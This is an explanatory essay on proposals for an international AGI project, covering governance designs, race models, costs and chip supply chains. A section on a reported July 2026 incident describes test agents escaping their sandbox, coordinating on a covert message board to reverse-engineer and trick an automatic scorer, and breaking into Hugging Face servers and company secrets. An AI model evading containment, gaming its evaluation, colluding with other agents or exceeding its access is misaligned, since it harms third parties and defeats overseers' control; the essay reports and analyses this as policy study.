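# Why governments might build an international AGI project and how private firms could take part

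## What is an international AGI project?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do. In an international AGI project, several governments would sponsor and meaningfully oversee the development of AGI. No such project exists. Anyone proposing one has to work out how governments would share control and, because private companies build the most capable AI systems today, what would happen to those companies.

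Both definitions come from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. Forethought's definition of AGI is stricter than many people's, since the system must also do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cite OpenAI's looser definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They also note that some people use AGI to mean superintelligence, which here means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The choice of definition could have legal effects, because interim arrangements under Forethought's draft treaty would run until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever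 comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived.

Oversight by governments does not guarantee accountability to the public. Public accountability is the duty to disclose and explain decisions, to be judged by an independent body and to face consequences. It yields three tests for any arrangement:

- Disclosure: can citizens, or at least their elected representatives, find out what the project is doing and why?
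- Independent judgement: does someone who neither runs the project nor profits from it assess its decisions?
- Consequences: can a court, a parliament or another body stop a bad decision, reverse it or remove the people responsible?

A purely governmental project can fail all three. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the United States paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Officials put a significant part of the money into a secret trust account and hid it from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress, who therefore could not question the spending.

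### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers make one through a frontier training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips process text, images and other data for months. This computation adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Engineers then refine the model with further training and test it before release.

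Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many, to train GPT-4. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. It would require a data centre with tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, 5 gigawatts of power (roughly the demand of a city of a million people), and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. In September 2024 he estimated that a single frontier run cost $10–100 million, with the price of the hardware spread over its working life, and that the computer cluster cost around ten times as much as the run. In January 2026 Forethought expected the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That figure extrapolates from a trend, but even a tenth of it would be too expensive for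 universities, start-ups and most governments acting alone.

A government needs more than money to get the chips, because few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of this supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods subject to nuclear export controls. Many of the proposals below therefore rely on controlling chips, which a government can count and withhold. Skilled staff are also scarce, and most of them work for the same few companies that hold the chips and the data.

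The finished model is a set of files containing its weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for the training, so a project that cannot protect its weights loses much of its reason to exist. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection on a five-level scale. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a hostile state requires the highest levels.

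In late 2026, companies still do the work toward AGI, mostly in the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a plan for countries other than the United States and China, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent. According to Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), middle powers have spent years failing to get close to the frontier.

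American supervision of these companies is largely voluntary. Under a 2026 executive order, companies may give the government up to 30 days to review a model before its release, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. The White House has also launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Its head, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on one in September, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. Such a body might do well on disclosure,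 but it is doubtful that it could pass the test of independent judgement as long as the companies it judges also create it.

### Four possible arrangements

Whether a joint project is a good idea depends on what would happen without it. Forethought compares a coalition of mostly democratic countries, including the United States, with three alternatives.

Regulated private development is the closest to the current system. Companies build AGI for themselves and governments set the rules, which could expand from today's reporting requirements to audits of data centres and government approval before release. This leaves power more dispersed and probably favours innovation. But competition gives companies reasons to hurry, and any developer that slows down when a model starts to look dangerous risks falling behind its rivals.

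A project run by one government, in practice the US government, could impose military-grade security and stop the race among domestic companies. It would also give one country's leaders sole control of the technology. Forethought worries most that this could lead to dictatorship, while Belfield stresses that other states might feel threatened enough to race or to threaten conflict.

A coalition dilutes that power, because each member has reason to insist on checks against the others. But it also adds bureaucracy, which could cause the project to fall behind or make incompetent decisions, and it gives more people access to secrets.

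A UN-led project would have the broadest claim to legitimacy and the best chance of including China. Forethought considers it less feasible than a coalition, more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, and likely to require larger concessions to authoritarian governments.

Belfield ranked three of these arrangements (private companies, one government, and the United States with its allies) on seven properties:

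| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy and safety | US-led allies | One government | Private companies |
| Security against theft | One government | US-led allies | Private companies |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | US-led allies | Private companies | One government |
| Feasibility | Private companies | One government | US-led allies |

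These rankings are one scholar's judgements and do not show how large the gaps are. The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties but last on feasibility, and the other six matter only if the project is feasible. Forethought also tentatively prefers a coalition. Its main reservations are that the regime would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could make decisions worse, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development.

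### From shared access to a world monopoly

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlines two bodies that are close to a joint project. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be an international public-private partnership. Its members would pool money to develop AI systems or commission them from leading companies, then extend access to societies that the market serves poorly. Those companies would keep their businesses and gain the partnership as a customer.

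The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on making AI reliable, using its own computing power and models that companies agreed to share. It need not be an intergovernmental body. Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in both designs. A Collaborative may spread dangerous systems by distributing powerful general-purpose ones. A Safety Project may draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and those companies may refuse it deep access for fear of being copied. Private companies could keep building their own frontier models under either plan, so neither is a full AGI project in the sense used here.

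MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in the same year, would take that freedom away. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. According to an article in TIME, private companies would no longer develop AGI. Member states, acting under a treaty, would order cloud providers to block all outside training runs above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Belfield's figure, training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much, so no company could lawfully have trained it again under this limit. Members would later track advanced chips and deny them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would remain legal.

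The consortium's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait. The first products would be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, which members could share at almost no cost. All countries could join, and Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China championing the plan together.

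*Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a means of democratic oversight, alongside a global cap on computing power. The facility's design is in tension with that aim. Staff would work in separate compartments, cut off from the internet, under non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after vetting. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable if the weights are as dangerous as the plan assumes, but it makes disclosure hard. Because MAGIC would have a monopoly, there would also be no comparable laboratory to check its staff's claims.

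Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single centre might slow safety research, and that the cap would have to keep falling because, as algorithms improve, less computation will produce an equally capable model. They explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree, though they suggest that a few countries could begin with national bans.

### What "CERN for AI" means, and where the comparison fails

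The TIME article also described MAGIC as a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already proposed the idea of a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre there. People have since used the phrase to mean very different things.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes an international AGI project as a merger of the existing frontier efforts into one highly secure and transparent project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for frontier training runs, with a separate agency to verify that countries keep to safe practices. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes a European institution for trustworthy AI that would cost 30–35 billion euros over three years. It would compete with the American companies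 that Brundage's project would absorb. Wright complains in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that some proposals do not make clear whether the aim is safer AI or more capable AI.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping descriptions of a "CERN for AI" into five concepts. It proposes testing the value of each with Porter's five forces, a business-strategy tool for analysing competition in an industry. According to a comment under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute counted 14 proposals and three existing projects that used the label in four different senses. The count is second-hand, and the commenter wrote the reply with an AI model, but the range of meanings matches what the proposals themselves contain. Because the label is used so loosely, a politician who endorses a "CERN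 for AI" has so far committed to very little.

The comparison with CERN is partly sound. Twelve European countries founded CERN under a binding treaty because none could match the scientific superpowers alone, as Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts. They pooled money for increasingly large and expensive particle accelerators, and frontier AI also needs expensive shared machinery.

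CERN does fundamental physics, though, and its results have little direct military use. Belfield points out that CERN, the ITER fusion experiment and the International Space Station could all include geopolitical rivals for this reason. A frontier model, by contrast, can help to write cyberweapons as well as software, and a member that stole the weights would hold a strategic asset. Open sharing suits a physics laboratory but would undermine an AGI project. CFG accepts this point in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* and recommends tiers of security instead of full openness.

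The other large difference is commercial. CERN's founders had no industry to displace, whereas AGI would be worth enormous sums to whoever sold it, and companies have already invested on that expectation. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks beyond both CERN and the Manhattan Project for this reason, arguing that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes and only secondarily for military or scientific ones.

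Speed is another concern. According to Seifert's timeline in *All sounds good except when you look*, CERN took almost four and a half years to go from the first speech to full ratification. OpenAI took about four years to go from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which used ten thousand times as much computation.

### Two plans built around the United States

Belfield concluded that a joint project with China was neither feasible nor desirable. He modelled his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies share costs with the United States and a private contractor leads the work. In his US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, governments and companies would jointly fund and build the computing clusters. The American government would make the final decisions, but allies and companies would have a right to be consulted and could leave. Companies would take part willingly because they could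 profit from the result.

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the US-led organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Each member's share of the votes would depend on its investment. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to decide most questions alone, but decisions on the model's basic aims, on releasing weights and on deployment would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. Companies could buy non-voting shares. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. China would not be a founding member but could join later.

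The later plans are much less ambitious than MAGIC. They start with fewer countries, leave the US government in charge of daily business, and offer companies contracts or profits instead of imposing MAGIC's prohibition. These changes make the plans easier to imagine, but they also mean that most of the world's people would live under decisions on which their governments had little or no vote. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. It describes the whole plan as a work in progress.

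### Has any government proposed one?

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed a joint AGI project. The closest in name is the Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, had endorsed by 4 October. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), it aims to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery, widen researchers' access to advanced computing and try new ways of funding science. It covers cooperation in using AI and gives the other signatories no say over how American companies develop it. US policy towards allies has otherwise focused on exporting American AI technology and making bilateral deals, as the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes.

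Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, and CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institutional design for it. Science|Business judges that the Commission's initiatives so far fall far short of the treaty that created the original CERN.

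## Would a joint project make AGI safer to develop?

A joint project could make AGI safer to develop by easing the competition that pushes developers to cut precautions. If governments merged the leading developers into one project, and that project was far enough ahead of its rivals, it could slow down or stop when a model looked dangerous. It would also have fewer sites to protect against theft. But a merged project may still have a rival abroad, its leaders may choose not to slow down, and a single site is a more attractive target.

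### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

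After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of being the winner. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at

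s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if this number is above 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

As a worked case, set µ = 1 and e = 1. Two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent. The same formula gives much lower risks when the teams are less hostile:

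| Number of teams | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend both merging teams and reducing enmity, for example through joint projects. But an allied project might reduce the number of teams while increasing enmity. Suppose it merged the Western developers and left one rival in China. If this cut the number of teams from three to two but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would increase from 33 to 50 percent.

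The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI is so powerful that nothing the losers do afterwards matters. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which leaves out customers who prefer a safer product and regulators who punish a reckless one. Merging two teams in the model removes a competitor but does not create a stronger one. No one has measured µ or e for real developers, and if µ is large, meaning that skill matters much more than risk-taking, everyone chooses total safety anyway. The model is good evidence about the direction of the pressures, but its percentages are not forecasts.

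Adding competitors can reduce the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

### What a lead makes possible

When all teams know one another's capabilities, how much safety the leader can maintain depends partly on its lead over the second-best team, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. The second team can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It gains from this only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2,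 which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that the same lead allows.

This is the simplest form of the argument from a secure lead. It also implies that public accountability can raise the risk, because whatever a project tells its own citizens about its progress it also tells its competitors, and close rivals who know they are close take more chances. With µ and e at 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67 percent risk, compared with 50 percent when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

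Forethought's case for a coalition depends on the coalition using its lead during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems doing AI research drive very fast progress. Even being able to pause for a few months at a time during this period could be very valuable, because researchers could test each generation of models before using it to build the next. Forethought's plan uses very large training runs to try to create this lead. The plan would make AGI arrive sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for giving developers more control, including the ability to stop and start development.

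Accelerating AGI development in order to pause later is risky, because the pause might never come. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson accept that pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead over China. However, bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Even with a longer lead, it would be politically hard to stop the project at the crucial moment if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

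They also doubt that competition among Western companies is as harmful as the race model implies. Governments can regulate it. Companies have reasons to examine their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they will build safer products if buyers want safety and can recognize it. Teams inside a single project could still race one another. Because the alternative to a merger is several regulated projects rather than an unregulated race, merging would probably improve safety less than the race model implies.

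### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring its models' hacking skills in isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or allowed them to communicate with each other. They gained internet access and a way to communicate by exploiting flaws in an internal software service, which they turned into a message board.

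METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were trying to get past a check that was not in OpenAI's version of the scorer.

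The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the software service, which erased the board, but the leaders of that response did not understand what the board had been used for. Agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI traced the activity only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

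OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. It later found that its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been switched on for these tests. In some earlier training runs, agents had received rewards for solutions they reached by breaking out of the intended limits, which may have taught them to do it again.

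The outside inquiry by METR and Redwood covered little of this. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The agreement excluded the quality of the safeguards and the full extent of the damage. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The explanation of why containment failed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

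Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents are strong evidence that private containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that competition is the reason. OpenAI blames faults in training, missing safeguards and poor handling of warnings, and does not mention pressure from rivals. It also paused some training afterwards, at what it describes as significant cost, so a private developer can stop for a while even in a competitive market.

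### Would a government site have been safer?

A government project could probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a service that had its own connection, and a facility with no outside connection would have closed that route. Belfield says the highest levels of protection would involve small windowless rooms, no personal devices, intrusive background checks and limits on foreign travel. He expects such rules to slow research and drive staff away, so companies are unlikely to adopt them unless a government requires their competitors to do the same.

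Isolation would not have corrected the agents' behaviour, though. A project that hired the same companies to train models by the same methods could expect the same cheating, and the agents could still have attacked the computers inside the facility. Government networks may not do much to stop such agents either. In a 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC plan and heads the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all the classified systems within hours. The essay does not explain the conditions under which this happened, so the quotation gives reason to doubt the networks' security but does not establish how weak it is.

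It is also unclear whether officials would have reacted sooner to the warnings in May and June. If they had not, outsiders might never have found out. Hugging Face was free to announce that someone had attacked it, and Alabama's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI. If a secret project damaged only its own systems, there would be no outside victim to announce it, and the project might be able to refuse a subpoena. Belfield acknowledges that secrecy is dangerous, and says it contributed to mistaken American fears of falling behind in bombers and missiles during the Cold War. He suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving Congress and the courts strong oversight powers.

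Merging projects would also have mixed effects on the risk of someone stealing the model's weights. Hadshar and Davidson note that a single project has fewer security systems that could fail and better access to government protection. But if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate projects combined, thieves would have more ways in. Attackers would also have reason to target it earlier and with more effort. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the resources to steal the weights and would have an even stronger motive to do so. Including allies brings further espionage risks. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

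### How much weight can Belfield's ranking bear?

Belfield's comparison of private, national and US-led allied projects, given in the previous section, looks very favourable to the allied one. If we add up the rankings on all seven properties, counting first place as 1 and third as 3, the allied project scores 10 (lower is better), while private companies and a national project score 16 each.

He considers companies the least safe because investors and limited cash push them to release products quickly, and because they do not bear all the harm they may cause. He thinks an allied project would be safer because several governments would have to see and discuss evidence before a major decision. He also expects its members to control most of the chip supply chain, giving them a lead that would reduce the pressure to hurry.

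Belfield presents these judgements as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Adding up the ranks makes the judgements look more precise than they are. It also gives feasibility, on which the allied project ranks last, the same weight as every other property. If feasibility counted more than four times as much as each of the others, private companies would have the best total. That weight would be defensible because all the other properties depend on feasibility.

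### One project, one point of failure

When several developers build AGI separately, a mistake at one may not be repeated at the others. A rival may use a different training method, notice a flaw in a competitor's model or hire an employee who wants to report misconduct. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. An enemy could also disable a centralised project's hardware with a single attack. Forethought's plan would spread the data centres across the founding members, with half of them in the United States. This reduces the danger but gives up some of the security advantage of a single site.

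The strongest reply is that each additional project adds another chance of disaster. If each of five developers independently had a 5 percent chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 percent. A single project with a 20 percent chance would still be safer overall, despite being four times as dangerous as any one of the five. This calculation applies only if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If other developers' systems could help contain a dangerous one, the single project's advantage would shrink or disappear.

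Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. They do not expect it to do much to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, and they worry more that a small group could use the project to seize power, which a later section examines. They say they could be wrong, for example if governments cannot regulate several companies well or if China lacks the chips to respond. Forethought later preferred a coalition, partly because it was making a different comparison, between a coalition whose members check one another and a project run by the US government alone.

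### Could an allied project provoke China?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for trying to win a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to start one. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed this, they would see an American or allied project as a threat to their state's survival. They might decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

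Better security does not solve this problem. If spies can steal the project's research, China keeps pace and the lead disappears, but if they can't, China has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project could be secret, but its size, power consumption and supply chain would reveal it. Or the rivals could believe that they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close, and nobody would have the time that a secure lead is supposed to provide for precautions.

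The same assumptions imply that the system would be harder to control. To gain a decisive advantage, a project would have to improve its AI so fast that no rival could catch up, and control methods are most likely to fail at that speed. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes failure more likely, but they take no position on how likely it is.

They think states could avoid a race, and describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would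 hold back. Governments that believe they can control superintelligence may well value racing alone that highly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan as one way China might try to slow a merged Western project.

Belfield replies that a rival would find an allied project less frightening than a national one. One president could secretly order a surprise attack with advanced AI, but a group of allies and companies would find it much harder to agree to one in secret. The project would also have to produce risk assessments and test results for its own members, and could show edited versions to China. Forethought's plan offers more concrete reassurance. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more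 likely. Non-member countries that follow the rules would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

These measures may help, but they would not remove the main cause of fear. The United States would have the most power in both plans, and a promise not to use a decisive weapon is hard to enforce once the weapon exists. The objection is weaker if the project stops at AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept that countries might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout their economies, in which case coming second would not be disastrous. But Forethought's project is meant to go on to build superintelligence.

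### Should governments prohibit superintelligence instead?

If racing to build superintelligence is dangerous and nobody knows how to control it, governments could agree that no one, including themselves, should build it. Miotti argues for such a prohibition in his essay because he sees no technical method for keeping humans in control of systems much smarter than they are. He also says that AI capabilities are improving far faster than researchers' understanding of them. A control method found by one developer would not help if another built superintelligence without it.

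He believes governments could enforce a ban because the chip supply chain is narrow and satellites can spot the data centres. Members of the agreement would monitor one another and respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

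Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in international cooperation and that rivalry with China makes an agreement hard to reach. He also expects that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He treats this as a reason to hurry, but it also casts doubt on whether a ban could last. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification because they think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is questionable in late 2026, because the companies closest to the frontier train commercial models with the same kinds of chips, data centres and staff that a superintelligence project would use.

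Forethought's plan would ban frontier training only outside the project. Unlike a complete ban, this would let the project's members keep developing the most useful kinds of AI while refusing to develop the most dangerous ones. Members would profit from the project, which would give them a reason to enforce the rules but also make it harder for them to stop development.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a less drastic option, in which several companies keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and careful approval may look sufficient at that level of risk. Miotti would not consider it sufficient, because he does not believe any developer could show that a superintelligence was safe. If he is right, a project with a secure lead would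 have to stay paused indefinitely, and its members would in effect be enforcing a ban on superintelligence.

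## Why would the United States share control?

The United States could probably pay for an AGI project alone, but it would need its allies' chips and chip-making machines. This dependence is its best reason to share control, but may not be reason enough, because the United States has so far obtained much of the cooperation it wants on chips without giving its allies a say over AI.

Forethought and Belfield give similar reasons for sharing control. Allies could help pay for the project, secure its supply of chips, contribute researchers, make it more legitimate and reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack. But American companies already pay for AI development, buy chips abroad and hire foreign researchers, so some of these reasons favour a joint project over a purely American government one, but not over leaving the work to companies.

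### Does Washington need allied money?

If a training run costs the $1 trillion that Forethought forecasts, the United States would pay $520 billion for 52 percent of the shares under Forethought's plan. The eight other founding members would pay $150 billion for 15 percent, an average of just under $19 billion each. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy another 23 percent. Countries that follow the rules would get the last 10 percent. If those shares are free, as they seem to be under the plan, the project would be $100 billion short. Covering the gap in proportion to members' investments would raise the American bill to about $578 billion.

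American companies already invest far more than the allies' $150 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent over $210 billion between July and September. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the allies' contribution in a little over two months. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for the large data-centre companies goes up to $1.163 trillion, as LaC News24 reports in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

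The comparison is rough. Most of this money buys data centres that will serve customers for years, and Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud business. No company could put its whole budget into one training run. The companies are also running short of cash. Over the past year the money they had left after investment fell by 70 percent, to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. But they can borrow without giving bondholders a vote on how to build AGI. Together with Oracle, the four companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, more than the allies would contribute.

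Allied money would matter more if the project cost more. In 2024 Belfield expected a run to cost only $10–100 billion within a decade. His figure may be lower than Forethought's partly because he spreads the price of the hardware over its working life. But if the largest commercial run costs $1 trillion and cost rises in proportion to size, the runs three or ten times larger in Forethought's plan would cost $3 trillion or $10 trillion.

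| Cost of the run | US share | Eight other founders' share | Other founders' share as a percentage of the four companies' 2026 capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $52 billion | $15 billion | 2% |
| $1 trillion | $520 billion | $150 billion | 21% |
| $3 trillion | $1.56 trillion | $450 billion | 62% |
| $10 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 205% |

If the project cost $3 trillion, the allies' share would be substantial, but the American share would be more than twice what the four companies are investing this year. Forethought acknowledges that even $1 trillion might be politically difficult to raise, and suggests starting fairly soon, while training runs are cheaper. The United States would also need its allies' money less if it started early.

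A joint project would save the US Treasury money only if the alternative were paying for everything itself. Under private development, investors bear most of the cost. Belfield argues that several governments could each borrow less, and that lenders might charge them less because the risk would be spread. He also expects the US government to want private money in the project, since companies and their investors already expect to profit from frontier AI. This second financial argument is stronger, but it supports including companies rather than allies.

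### Who supplies the chips?

ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns.

| Supplier | What it provides | Alternatives in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASML (Netherlands) | EUV lithography machines | None on the market |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips | Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but could not quickly replace TSMC's output |
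| SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors | Micron, an American company with a smaller share of the market |
| Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu and others (Japan) | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them | Other suppliers for some products, though chipmakers must test any substitute first |

ASML is struggling to meet demand, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (2026). Forethought suggests that a joint project could put the United States at the front of the queue, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and perhaps reserve the best chips for the project. Belfield points out that a new project would have to order the next generation of chips, because other buyers would already have claimed the current one.

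Large customers can make such commitments without a treaty. Fitzgerald reports that Google alone has promised $924 billion of future purchases. A government guarantee would still help a supplier that feared demand would collapse just after it built a factory. But the United States could offer that guarantee as a buyer, without giving the supplier's home country any control over AGI.

### How much bargaining power do the suppliers have?

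Forethought lists threats that allies could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. Countries that supply chips and EUV machines could withhold them or sell them to China instead. No American company could quickly replace ASML, which makes the EUV machines, so the potential damage is large.

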